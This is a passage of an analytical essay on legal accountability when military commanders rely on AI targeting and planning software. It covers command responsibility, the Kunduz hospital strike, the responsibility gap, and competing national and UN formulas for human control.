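Suppose analysts under pressure to fill a target list mark houses as military although they know families live there. If a colleague's complaint about this sits unopened in the commander's inbox, the commander still had the information, because ICTY appeal judges held in the *Čelebići* case of 2001, about a prison camp in Bosnia, that a superior need not have read such a report. The judges also held that a superior is not liable merely for failing to look for information. So if no complaint exists because the commander abolished the weekly review that would have produced one, the commander is probably not liable under the Protocol's wording, but may be under "should have known". ICC judges at an early stage of the case against the Congolese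 politician Jean-Pierre Bemba interpreted that phrase as requiring commanders to take steps to inform themselves. Miller, a US Army lawyer, likewise describes in *Command Responsibility* (2021) a duty to seek out reasonably available information, and warns that commanders may not rely on assurances they should have known to be unreliable.

All four standards concern what a superior knew about crimes by other people. When a program marks the boarding house as a headquarters, nobody has committed a crime yet. Khachatryan writes in *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability* that algorithms have no legal personality and cannot form intent. An analyst who passes the mark on in good faith has not committed a crime either, because the same mistake protects both the analyst and the commander. The more convincing a program's false output is, the less likely anyone below the commander is to have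 committed the crime that command responsibility requires.

The doctrine still applies when people use software criminally. An operator might lower the threshold for marking someone as a fighter, knowing that this will add civilians such as shopkeepers to the list. A commander who sees the list triple overnight and learns why must stop the operator and report the matter. Article 86(2) also goes further than the Rome Statute in covering breaches of the Protocol as well as crimes, and disciplinary as well as criminal responsibility. An analyst who skips a feasible check commits a breach, and a superior who knowingly tolerates the habit can face discipline.

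### Could the doctrine cover software by analogy?

West (2024), in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, describes Peter Margulies's proposal for "dynamic diligence", under which a unit using autonomous weapons would continuously monitor them, adapt them to changing conditions and be able to shut them down. Miller argues that commanders' existing duties to train their forces and investigate possible violations allow for accountability even when an autonomous weapon does something nobody foresaw. By the same reasoning, a commander who should have known that advisory software was producing unlawful recommendations, and did nothing, would be accountable for them as if an officer had written them.

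The analogy has some appeal because commanders do not control every shot their troops fire either. They control operations through training, limits and supervision, and can control a program in much the same way. The analogy would also help prosecutors, because "should have known" is far easier to prove than the intent that Article 30 requires.

Kgomosotho objects that this distorts the doctrine. Commanders have to instruct and discipline their subordinates, but a program cannot understand an obligation, and punishing it would achieve nothing. He would stop applying the language of command to software and hold the operator, programmer or decision-maker directly liable for their own actions. The Rome Statute supports his view. Article 28 refers to crimes "committed by forces", and Article 22 requires judges to interpret definitions of crimes strictly, without extending them by analogy, and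 to resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused.

His objection is decisive for criminal trials, since a conviction by analogy would make the commander an accessory to a crime that has no perpetrator. It is weaker against Miller's proposal as a standard for running a headquarters, because commanders can sensibly supervise a program as closely as they would a new officer, whether or not a court could convict them for failing to.

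### Military offences and discipline

Military law punishes poor performance of duty as well as deliberate wrongdoing. Under Article 92 of the US military code, dereliction of duty has three elements: the accused had a duty, knew or reasonably should have known of it, and failed in it wilfully, through neglect or through culpable inefficiency. Britain's Armed Forces Act 2006 makes it an offence to perform a duty negligently. Neither offence requires that anyone died or that the commander intended to harm civilians.

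The prosecutor does have to identify the duty. If standing orders require a second source before a strike on a building that a program has marked, a commander who skips that step has plainly failed in a duty. If a headquarters has written no rules for using its software, its officers are harder to prosecute, because the prosecutor must derive the duty from the law of war and the custom of the service, and the defence can argue that everybody worked the same way.

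Where negligence is enough for guilt, an American court-martial accepts a mistake of fact as a defence only if the mistake was both honest and reasonable, so a commander who trusted an AI system's output without question has a weak defence. If people die, the commander could also be charged with negligent homicide. Without a trial, a senior officer can reprimand the commander, remove them from command or order retraining. These measures are quick and need less proof, but the armed force whose conduct is in question decides whether to use them.

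### The state's own responsibility

A state can be responsible even when no individual is guilty. According to the ICRC's casebook, international law traditionally treats violations as committed by states, and Article 25 of the Rome Statute does not affect that responsibility. West sets out the general rules, which the UN's International Law Commission drafted in 2001. A state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches its obligations. Everything its armed forces do in a conflict is attributable to it, even if they exceed their orders. The state must then stop the conduct, guarantee where appropriate that it will not happen again, and make full reparation.

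An officer who acts on an AI program's advice is still an officer of the state, so the decision is easy to attribute to the state. It is harder to determine whether an honest mistake breaches the law. Kgomosotho calls humanitarian law an effects-based framework, which suggests that hitting civilians is enough for a breach. *The Conduct of Hostilities, Attack Effects, and Criminal Accountability* takes the opposite view, that compliance depends on the attacker's judgement in the circumstances at the time. The Protocol's wording mostly favours the second view, because its proportionality rule concerns the harm an attacker expects and its verification rule requires only what is feasible. A state whose commander did everything feasible therefore has a good argument that it broke no rule by striking the wrong building.

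The argument is weaker if the state caused the mistake. A ministry may have bought a program trained on desert compounds, sent it to a crowded city and never told commanders how often it failed there. Each commander might reasonably have trusted the program, but the state knew or could have found out about the failures. A claimant could argue that the state breached its own duties to take constant care and ensure respect for the law. That claim would not depend on any commander's state of mind, but the victims would still need a government or court willing to take it up.

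### One strike and four states of mind

Suppose a program wrongly marks a boarding house for displaced families as an enemy command post. The commander approves a strike, and eleven people die. The war is between states, and the ICC has jurisdiction. In every version below, command responsibility arises only if a human subordinate committed a crime. The other results are predictions based on the wording of the rules, and judges could disagree.

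| What the commander knew | War crime under the Rome Statute | War crime if recklessness is enough | Military offence | Breach by the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sign of error | No | No | No, after proper checks | Doubtful |
| A known error rate | Very unlikely | Possible if the staff skipped checks | Likely if the staff skipped checks | Likely if the staff skipped checks |
| A warning, which the commander ignored | Only if the commander believed it | Likely | Very likely | Very likely |
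| Chose not to ask | Possible by inference | Likely | Very likely | Very likely |

A program that had tested well in similar towns marked the building as a target. A drone crew saw nothing to contradict it, the staff made the other checks they had time for, and there was no sign of error. The commander made a reasonable mistake of fact, so nobody is liable. That is hard on the families, but the result would be the same if a trusted informant had been wrong.

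In the second version, the commander knew that one in ten of the buildings the program marked was civilian. A 10% risk is far from virtual certainty, so this strike does not meet the Rome Statute's standard. But after a hundred such strikes, if the errors are independent, the chance of having hit no civilian building is about 1 in 38,000. A prosecutor could argue that the commander was virtually certain of hitting civilians over the campaign. The defence would reply that the commander meant to hit a military target in each attack. The crime requires an intention to make civilians the object of the attack, which favours the defence. Under the *Galić* standard, liability depends on whether the risk was justified. A commander who used the program's marks only as leads and had each one checked ran a much smaller risk than one who struck on the marks alone.

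An hour before the strike, an analyst messaged the third commander to report children at the door. If the commander believed the message and went ahead, a court could find that the commander intentionally directed the attack at a civilian building. If the commander honestly thought the analyst had confused two streets, that belief defeats the charge at the ICC, though judges may infer from a clear and specific message that nobody could have disbelieved it. Most people would consider it reckless to ignore the message without making a phone call, and nearly all would consider it negligent. If a deputy read the message, believed it and let the strike proceed, the deputy may have committed a crime. A commander who then learned of this and covered it up could be liable as the deputy's superior.

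The last commander suspected that the building was civilian and told the staff not to open the latest footage. Common-law systems call this wilful blindness and often treat it as knowledge. The US Supreme Court's test, from a 2011 patent case, requires that the accused believed a fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Article 30 of the Rome Statute has no such rule. The statute's drafters did write "consciously disregarded information" into the test for civilian superiors, so the defence could argue that they left the idea out of Article 30 deliberately. The prosecutor would answer that the order not to look is itself evidence of what the commander knew. A commander who merely forgot to ask would be negligent at most.

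### The Kunduz hospital strike

A similar error occurred without AI on 3 October 2015, when an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The crew was supporting US special forces and Afghan troops, and was looking for a building that the Taliban controlled. It instead fired on a trauma centre about 400 metres away that generally matched the building's description, according to the *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* issued by CENTCOM, the US command responsible for the region. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity running the centre, had given American officials the correct coordinates. These were in the No Strike List, a database of protected sites, but the crew could not readily access it during the strike.

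Firing began at about 2:08 in the morning. American officials began receiving calls about an attack on the hospital at about 2:19. The messages passed through several levels of command before the special forces commander on the ground realised what was happening and halted the strike at about 2:38. MSF later reported that 42 people had been killed.

CENTCOM (2016) announced that nobody in the aircraft or on the ground had known that the target was a hospital, and blamed the strike on human error, failed equipment and fatigue. The ground commander had justified the strike as self-defence, but investigators found it "a disproportional response to a threat that did not exist", as PBS's *Punishments but no criminal charges in U.S. attack on hospital* reported. The general commanding US forces in Afghanistan concluded that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed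 conflict, but not that they had committed a war crime, a label CENTCOM said was typically reserved for intentional acts.

*Pentagon disciplines 16 for deadly attack on Doctors Without Borders hospital* (Los Angeles Times, 2016) reports that 16 people faced administrative measures. One officer lost command and had to leave Afghanistan, six received counselling, seven received letters of reprimand and two went for retraining. None faced a court-martial (Eckel, 2016, *Pentagon says Afghan hospital strike not a war crime*).

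According to The Washington Times (2016), General Joseph Votel, then head of CENTCOM, told reporters that an unintentional action was outside "the realm of a war crime". That is close to right under the Rome Statute's standard for attacks on civilians, but too broad under the *Galić* standard, because someone can attack recklessly without intending to hit a hospital. It also does not explain why no one was tried for a lesser offence such as dereliction, which requires only neglect. The investigators had called several people's responses to the warnings inadequate. According to CENTCOM's summary, senior commanders considered administrative measures appropriate because the errors were unintentional and equipment had failed. The commanders had discretion and could have decided differently.

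The minutes after 2:19 are the hardest to judge. Some officials had heard that the hospital was under attack, the aircrew knew where its own shells were landing, and the database held the hospital's coordinates, but it was at first unclear who was firing. A criminal court needs one person who had connected these facts. Planning software can divide knowledge in the same way if one database holds a school's location, a separate model marks the building as military, and the officer who approves the strike sees only that mark.

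Critics wanted an outside investigation. MSF's president found it incomprehensible that nobody had called off the attack, Courthouse News reported, and Amnesty International questioned the Pentagon's record of policing itself. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) shows that the general in charge of the forces involved signed the decision on the findings ten days after the date on the investigators' report. He had brought in three generals from outside Afghanistan to investigate, but he himself decided on measures for twelve of the sixteen people.

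The United States made condolence payments to more than 170 people and families and set aside $5.7 million to rebuild. It presented the payments as expressions of sympathy, which avoids admitting that it legally owed them. CENTCOM also reported that aircraft systems now have the No Strike List loaded before take-off, so that crews rely less on messages sent after launch.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

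In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for cases where learning machines cause harm that neither their makers nor their users could predict. Campaigners against autonomous weapons adopted the term. They argue that so many people build, test and operate these weapons that investigators may never find who was at fault, and will struggle to prove intent even if they do.

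West considers these fears overblown. She thinks they rest on the false assumption that someone must be criminally liable whenever civilians die, and that the useful comparison is with what happens without AI. Conventional missiles, for example, also involve many people. Her main argument is that the commander is responsible for the decision to rely on the system. In her view, a commander may not use a system without good reason to think it performs at least as well as the available staff, and using it anyway breaks the law even if nobody is hurt. Where software fails unforeseeably and nobody was at fault, she would hold the state responsible.

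West is right that reliance is a choice, and military law can already punish a careless one. She is less convincing when she holds that a commander who did not reasonably understand the system is liable if "a war crime ensues". In the boarding-house case, a war crime has occurred only if somebody acted with intent, or at least recklessness. Carelessness about software is neither, so the commander's breach of Article 57 is not by itself a war crime.

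AI can also widen the gap. If an analyst marks the boarding house as military without caring whether it is, a court that accepts recklessness could convict the analyst, and perhaps also a superior who knew of the practice. If a program marks the house instead, neither conviction is possible. That leaves the commander, who honestly believed the house was military, and the developers and testers, who are liable as helpers under the Rome Statute only if they acted for the purpose of facilitating the crime. Their negligence might be an offence under domestic law, but a prosecutor would have to trace a death in one town to a testing decision made years earlier in another country.

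The gap is narrower than the campaigners fear and older than AI, as Kunduz shows. It consists mainly of deaths caused by serious carelessness, for which the available penalties are small. In American law, simple neglect of duty carries at most three months' confinement, with longer terms if someone dies. Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, has proposed "war torts", under which states would pay for serious harm by autonomous weapons without proof that any individual was guilty. That would compensate families but not punish the careless commander. A parliament could do so by making it an offence to approve an attack while recklessly relying on an unverified recommendation, with a maximum sentence that reflects the deaths. Prosecutors would not then have to treat the software as a subordinate or prove that the commander wanted civilians dead.

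## What states and institutions mean by human control

An offence of reckless reliance would apply only after an attack had gone wrong. Governments have put more effort into stating beforehand how much of a decision people must make themselves. Their statements share words such as "judgement" and "control", but some are not binding, and others apply only to weapons, which excludes most planning software.

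### How "meaningful human control" lost ground

The British campaign group Article 36, named after the treaty rule on legal review, put forward the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, shortly before states began discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations. It means that people must have enough understanding, time and power to decide on the use of force, not merely approve it. An operator who presses the fire button whenever a computer signals a target would not be exercising such control.

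The United States preferred the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which its policy has used since 2012, and American officials explained why in a 2018 paper for the UN talks. An operator can control every function of a weapon and still exercise almost no judgement by simply approving whatever strike the machine recommends. A commander may also have thought hard before firing a guided missile that nobody can steer after launch. The officials were writing about weapons, but an operator who approves every recommendation is also the main worry with planning software.

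The word "appropriate" is imprecise because each government decides for itself what it means. "Meaningful" has proved no more precise. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) note in *Meaningful Human Command* that the debate over the term has never reached consensus, and that the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead.

That wording let the amount of control vary with the situation and left open when people had to exercise it. In 2025, delegates were still discussing whether control could come before a weapon selected its target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a newsletter on the talks. In a United Nations transcript, one delegation objected to draft wording under which people would keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout a system's operation. It argued that this implied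 constant control and so contradicted the idea of autonomy. By September 2026, delegates were speaking simply of "control and human judgment".

### The formulas side by side

| Instrument | Central words | Legal force | Covers planning tools? | What it asks of commanders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Binding within the Pentagon | No, weapons only | Use these weapons with appropriate care and within the law |
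| Pentagon AI strategy (2026) | "any lawful use" | Binding within the Pentagon | Yes | Adopt AI quickly, within existing law |
| UK JSP 936 (2024) | "clearly defined means by which human control is exercised" | Binding within the Ministry of Defence | Yes | Know who is responsible and how they keep control |
| NATO principles (2021) | "appropriate levels of judgment and care" | Political commitment | Yes | Keep human responsibility clear and be able to switch a system off |
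| Political Declaration (2023) | "appropriate context-informed judgments" | Political commitment | Yes | Learn a system's limits and guard against automation bias |
| A Coruña *Pathways to Action* (2026) | "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement" | Political commitment | Yes, by name | Train before use, keep records, make responsibility clear |
| UN expert group's elements (2026) | Control and human judgement, in the chair's summary | Not binding in themselves | Largely not | Understand a weapon's expected effects and keep control of its use |

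The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. The 2023 version requires senior officials to approve most weapons that select and engage targets by themselves, once before development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary can waive this in urgent cases. That version was still current in February 2026, when OpenAI published terms from its Pentagon contract that cited it by date. The Pentagon can replace the directive without a vote in Congress, so an American commander should check that headquarters has the latest version.

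The directive does not require such approval for software that only recommends targets to a person. Some of the most senior officials in the department would review a drone that picks out a vehicle and attacks it, but not a program that proposes a thousand vehicles for officers to approve, though the program could contribute to far more deaths.

The Pentagon's AI strategy, which Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth signed in January 2026, covers planning tools, including the AI agents the department is developing for campaign planning. It focuses mainly on speed. Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't quite do what its users intend. He also ordered the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, which stops suppliers from adding their own limits. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for fully autonomous weapons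 and mass domestic surveillance, and its designation as a supply-chain risk grew out of that dispute. An American commander therefore cannot count on the supplier's terms to rule out careless use. The limits come from the law and the command's own written rules.

Britain has gone further in turning principles into administrative requirements. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, applies to all defence uses of AI, including planning. It requires defence organisations to appoint a senior officer responsible for AI and to define how people will control a system throughout its life. An auditor can check whether an organisation has done this, but it is harder to check whether the commander of a particular operation had real control, because a headquarters can define a means of control on paper without giving anyone time to use it.

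In 2021, NATO allies adopted six principles for the military use of AI. One is that people must be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than fifty states have endorsed, calls on states to train both the people who use AI and those who approve its use to understand its capabilities and limitations. That includes officers who approve a plan without using the software themselves.

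Most of these texts use the word "appropriate" or a similar one. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks in June, criticises the Declaration and similar initiatives for abstract language about "responsibility" that may obscure duties states already have. The criticism is fair when applied to headline phrases such as "appropriate care", which alone give an investigator little to work with. The supporting duties are more useful because an investigator can find out whether an officer received training, whether anyone tested the software for the task, and whether a person could have stopped it.

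### A Coruña, and who stayed away

The third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series started by the Netherlands and South Korea, took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Its outcome document, *Pathways to Action*, states that decision-support systems should support human judgement and not replace it. Of the formulas for human control, this is the closest to a commander's work with planning software. Under the document, how much human involvement is appropriate depends on the operation, on what the system does, and on human factors such as training and fatigue.

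The rest of the document sets out tasks that a headquarters could adopt unchanged. Operators and people in the chain of command should complete structured training and familiarisation before operational use. Armed forces should test each system for defined uses and limit it to those uses. They should keep audit trails and plan for investigations, with digital forensics if necessary. Under the document, people are also accountable for omissions, which would include an officer's failure to act on a warning they saw.

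None of this is legally binding, and the endorsing states only "invite", "encourage" and "consider". They also left out three of the five core recommendations made by a commission that REAIM itself had set up, as RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) points out. The three were a legally binding agreement to keep human control over decisions to authorise nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue, and a network of experts.

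Support has shrunk as well. More than 50 countries endorsed the first summit's document in 2023, and more than 60 endorsed the second's in 2024. In Spain, 85 states attended, but only 40 had endorsed the resulting document by late February. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) listed 45 by July, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, Pakistan, Turkey and Ukraine. The list did not include the United States, which had endorsed both earlier documents, or China, which had endorsed the first. RSIS, a Singaporean institute, treats endorsement as a measure of states' willingness to limit military AI and considers the fall a cause for concern.

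Israel is also missing from the list. The public record on AI in targeting is fullest for American and Israeli systems, so the text that addresses such software most directly does not politically commit the two governments best known for using it. It still has some practical value for their officers. An American staff can keep an audit trail even if Washington has not endorsed the paragraph recommending one, and in a joint headquarters it will work beside British or German officers whose governments have endorsed it.

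### What the UN expert group agreed about weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects. On 4 September 2026, after meeting for 30 days over three years, an expert group of the treaty's members adopted by consensus a set of elements for a possible instrument.

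Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the result the following week at a meeting recorded in the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements require control and human judgement to ensure that the use of these weapons complies with the international law applicable in armed conflict. They also specify how people exercise that control and list measures related to it. Other elements concern accountability and require that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect.

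Much of the bargaining came at the end. On 3 September, the chair removed a paragraph on matters such as manufacturing, which Austria and Brazil regretted. Switzerland called what remained the minimum needed to move forward, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of that day's session. More cuts followed. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that weakened the text. The adopted version no longer mentions design and development, ethical considerations, or the predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability of a weapon.

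For this reason, nobody should quote the drafts as if states had agreed to them. The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contained a detailed list of ways to keep control, such as limits on target types, area, duration and the number of engagements. The list helps show what delegates had in mind, but the operative words are in the final report, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

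Governments also disagree about what the adopted words commit them to. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said shortly before adoption that "control and human judgment" sets no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and does not require constant direct control of a weapon at every phase. Turkey also understood the text to allow autonomous functions within limits that a person has authorised beforehand. Other states may read the same text more strictly, so consensus on the phrase is weak evidence that they agree on how much a commander has to do.

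### Why planning tools largely fall outside

The elements concern weapons that can identify, select and engage targets, so they do not cover software that only advises a person. A headquarters could therefore follow every element and still approve AI-generated plans without reading them.

At the last session before adoption, the chair recorded the group's understanding that a "specific group of targets" means a grouping, such as a particular enemy formation, that the people planning or deciding on the attack have themselves determined. If they give a weapon only a category, such as any tank in a valley, and the weapon selects which objects to attack, it counts as a lethal autonomous weapon.

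Suppose a planning tool recommends attacking a certain formation and an officer approves within seconds. Formally, a person has determined the target group. The chair's reading assumes that people made this choice themselves and does not address how much of it the software had already made for them. The elements therefore depend on a human decision whose quality they do not directly regulate.

Planning software could also come under them if engineers connected it to a weapon so that its selections led to attacks with no one intervening. The chair explained that the test is what a system can do, not what it was designed for. A commander should therefore ask whether the planning tool can pass a target to a weapon without a person acting in between. If it can, the system may need to be treated as part of a weapon, regardless of what it is called in the contract.

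### Two more years

The treaty's Review Conference met in Geneva in November 2026 and gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument, but states did not agree to be bound by it. Anews reported that the group will also recommend the instrument's legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters, reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules within a fairly short time. Brazil, Austria and five other states had formally proposed negotiating such rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties could have blocked the proposal.

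Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted a missed opportunity. It pointed out that the month before, 163 states had voted in a General Assembly committee to support a call to negotiate an instrument.

Even a binding protocol in 2028 would probably not cover most planning tools, given the subject of the talks. States are discussing those tools separately, through General Assembly resolutions on AI in the military domain passed in 2024 and 2025. The second resolution called for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. Informal exchanges cannot create duties, so commanders who use planning software will have to work with national policy and the existing law of war for some years.

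### The case for a binding rule

The minister who signed a national policy can withdraw it at any time. A treaty is much harder to abandon, and it holds every party to the same minimum, so no army has to fear that its own restraint will put it at a disadvantage against another party. Austria told the November conference's preparatory meeting that without legal clarity the world would get a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations", and the formulas in the table suggest that this has already happened.

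The ICRC mainly argues that general rules do not deal with particular dangers. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which they would not seriously risk attacking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. It also wants other autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a time and then carries only civilians again. A weapon that has learned to treat such a bus as a target may strike it after the troops have left.

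The bus is also a problem for planners. If software puts it on a target list on Monday because soldiers were aboard, an officer who approves the list on Thursday may be approving an attack on commuters. No treaty on autonomous weapons would prevent this, but the reasoning behind the ICRC's proposal applies. The more a target's status depends on how it is being used, the more recent the human check has to be.

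The effects of a treaty are less certain. "Meaningful human control" would need a definition that courts and military staffs could apply, and precise wording can be lost when every state has to agree, as it was in September's late deletions. The states that use these systems most might also stay out. Supporters can reply that a treaty without them would still bind its members and put pressure on the rest, though this is a prediction.

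### The case that existing law is enough

Russia told the same United Nations meeting that humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It agreed that human control is an important part of complying with the law, but wanted each state to choose the forms and methods of that control. The United States also says existing law is enough, according to a Reuters report published by ThePrint in March.

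There are substantive arguments for this position. The existing duties apply to every attack, including attacks with technology that did not exist when diplomats wrote those duties. A new rule might require a particular form of control, such as approval of each engagement, even if another arrangement later proves safer for civilians. Russia argued that autonomous weapons may reduce harm, and if that is true of some of them, a broad ban would lead to avoidable deaths.

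The argument is stronger for planning tools than for autonomous weapons. When a program only advises, a person decides on the attack, and the law already addresses that person. This is less clear when a weapon chooses its target hours after anyone last checked.

Existing law does not specify how long a staff must spend on each recommendation or how much an officer should know about a model's errors. Judges are unlikely to settle either question, because so few strikes reach a court. A government that rejects new international rules therefore has more reason to write detailed national ones. If it wants the methods of control left to states but issues none of its own, its commanders will have to invent them during a war.

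### Command instead of control

Hepworth and colleagues reject the word "control" for a different reason. They argue that it implies machines with little autonomy and people who manage every action. In their view, the human role moves from controlling machines to commanding them as machines become able to do more by themselves, so they propose the term "meaningful human command".

The distinction between command and control comes from military doctrine. Australia, which issued a policy on military AI in March 2026, describes command in its 2024 doctrine as having responsibility, authority and accountability, making decisions, and leading. Control is narrower and concerns carrying out orders.

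The proposal also builds on mission command, the philosophy that NATO and many Western armies profess. A commander states the purpose of the operation, sets limits and the acceptable risk, trusts subordinates to work out the details, and monitors progress. Generals are still considered in charge even though they don't direct every platoon. On this view, a commander can be just as much in charge of a capable machine by giving it a clear purpose and firm limits and watching what it does.

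This is a realistic account of how people run large organisations, and it emphasises the commander's intent, which people tend to neglect when they argue about buttons and approvals. A staff can check each target carefully and still carry out a plan that has drifted from what the commander wanted to achieve.

The difficulty is mutual trust, which in Australian doctrine rests on shared confidence and on competence at the task in question. A commander can test a program's competence, but the results hold only for conditions like those of the test. A lieutenant can ask about an order that makes no sense and has a legal duty to refuse one that is plainly criminal, whereas a program has no duties. Hepworth and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They assess which principles of mission command a machine can meet, and for several they answer "Yes and No", depending on the context.

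The concept adequately describes the commander's own job, but it doesn't justify checking less. When a commander uses a machine where a subordinate's judgement would normally catch an error, the commander has to replace that judgement with another safeguard, such as a tighter limit or a second officer.

Their paper also warns anyone drafting rules that some AI systems influence what commanders think and decide without recommending anything. These systems only combine data into a shared picture of the situation. A rule that covers only "recommendations" would not apply if such a system left a refugee camp off its map.

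### A moratorium on AI in targeting

In June 2026, Human Rights Watch proposed that states stop using any AI system, including generative AI, as the basis for targeting decisions until they have safeguards. The proposal is about decision support, since the organisation deals with autonomous weapons separately. It also calls for immediate openness about AI's role in the use of force.

It gives three reasons. First, armed forces are adopting AI faster than they can test it, so systems are being tested in combat. Withdrawing a bad system later does not help the people it has already harmed, and data from one war may be a poor guide to another. Second, AI allows attacks at a pace that leaves no time for precautions. British forces, for example, tried out a targeting system called ASGARD in Estonia in 2025 and said it could cut the targeting process from hours or days to minutes. Third, opaque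 software weakens the judgement of the people who are supposed to check it. Secrecy, commercial confidentiality and missing documents can make a system opaque even when engineers could in principle explain it.

The most persuasive point is about pace. Human Rights Watch argues that an attacker who creates time pressure by choosing a fast method cannot then use that pressure as an excuse. A commander is short of time only by choice if the attack could have waited an hour but the staff were given two minutes because the software had a long queue of targets.

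The evidence of harm is weaker support for a complete halt. Human Rights Watch has documented four Israeli digital tools that relied on faulty data and rough approximations in Gaza, and cites critics who blamed errors in the war with Iran on too much reliance on AI. These are good grounds for concern, but they do not establish how often officers without the software would have made similar mistakes. Whether a halt would save lives depends on that comparison.

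The moratorium's effect also depends heavily on what "basis" means. If it means that no one may attack based solely on a model's output, the moratorium adds little to the existing duty to verify targets. If it covers every use of AI that contributes to a targeting decision, the moratorium would also suspend tools that search footage for children. One condition for lifting the moratorium is that all systems be explainable. Today's large neural networks may not meet that condition for a long time, if ever, so a temporary halt could become a lasting ban. Supporters could answer that software nobody can explain should have no part in deciding who dies. Opponents would ask whether it makes fewer mistakes than the tired analysts it replaces, but hardly anybody outside the armed forces now has the data to answer.

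### Where the rivals agree

The adopted UN elements are a fair guide to what states agree on about weapons, because states on both sides of the treaty dispute did not block them. They include human judgement and control, an understanding of the expected effects, and accountability. The policies on planning tools contain much the same requirements, with more detail about how to meet them.

Every position puts responsibility on people. In practice, a named officer should answer for each decision, and everyone involved should know who that officer is before the operation starts. This is easy to neglect when officers share a screen, because a dozen of them can look at the same recommended target and each assume that another has checked it.

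States and institutions broadly agree that people must understand a system before they rely on it. The Political Declaration and the A Coruña document extend this to those who approve its use. Hepworth and colleagues' account of trust also requires this understanding, since people who trust a system without knowing how competent it is are only hoping it will work. Testing also has wide support in principle, though governments differ over how much is enough and who should see the results.

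Records are more contentious. Human Rights Watch wants traceability in all systems and the A Coruña states favour audit trails, but the UN group dropped its reference to traceability. The states that wanted it removed have not argued publicly that a commander is better off without a record. An officer who acted properly will need one as much as an investigator will.

Finally, most of the positions rely on limits that people set and a machine may not change. For weapons, the December draft listed limits on targets, area, duration and number of engagements. For planning software, the nearest equivalent is the A Coruña document's call to tie each system to defined uses. A headquarters must still write down those uses and the tasks the software must leave to the staff.

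## Deciding in advance what the system may do

The headquarters should write this list before it installs the software. Otherwise officers will decide what the software is for while using it under pressure. Assaad and Dorsey point out in *Designing Lawful Military AI* (2025) that Maven began as a tool for analysing video, and that operators who experimented with it later used it for targeting. A lawyer who had approved Maven for video analysis would not have considered its use in targeting.

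The staff first lists the tasks the system will do and decides which judgements stay with people, because lawyers and testers need a description of the intended use before they can assess it. The commander then uses their findings to set limits and decide what everyone needs to learn. Before the software goes live, the commander also names the people who may switch it off.

### Listing the tasks

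"Support to planning" is too vague to be a task, because any use would fit it. A usable task description includes the input, the output and the person who acts on the output, such as "summarise the last 24 hours of intelligence reports, with a link to each, for the intelligence duty officer". A tester can test that task, and the duty officer can tell when somebody is using the software for something else.

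An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's forum for professional discussion, proposes a grid for deciding in advance what an AI may do. It combines five phases of targeting, three speeds (deliberate, dynamic and time-sensitive) and three roles for the AI (supporting a decision, recommending one, and recommending and executing one). Each of the 45 resulting cells would hold its own rule, which the article leaves for the Australian military to write. Few headquarters could work with 45 rules, but the grid prompts planners to ask whether a permission given for an attack prepared over several days should also apply to an attack on a rocket launcher that is about to move.

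For each task, the staff writes down the judgement that the software must leave to a person. The software may list every building within 300 metres of a proposed target, but an officer decides whether the attack can go ahead so close to them. It may also forecast how many lorries a move needs, but the commander decides whether to accept the risk of using the road.

### Extending the commander's will or replacing it

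A system that does part of the work towards a goal its user has chosen extends the user's will, but it replaces that will if its output settles something the user has not decided. A commander who asks for every bridge in the sector that can carry a 60-tonne tank has specified what the system should find, and an engineer can check the answer. If the commander asks which bridge to destroy first, the answer depends on how the delay to the enemy is weighed against the townspeople's route to hospital and the division's own need for a crossing next week. Unless the commander has said how much each of these matters, the developer's default settings will determine the answer.

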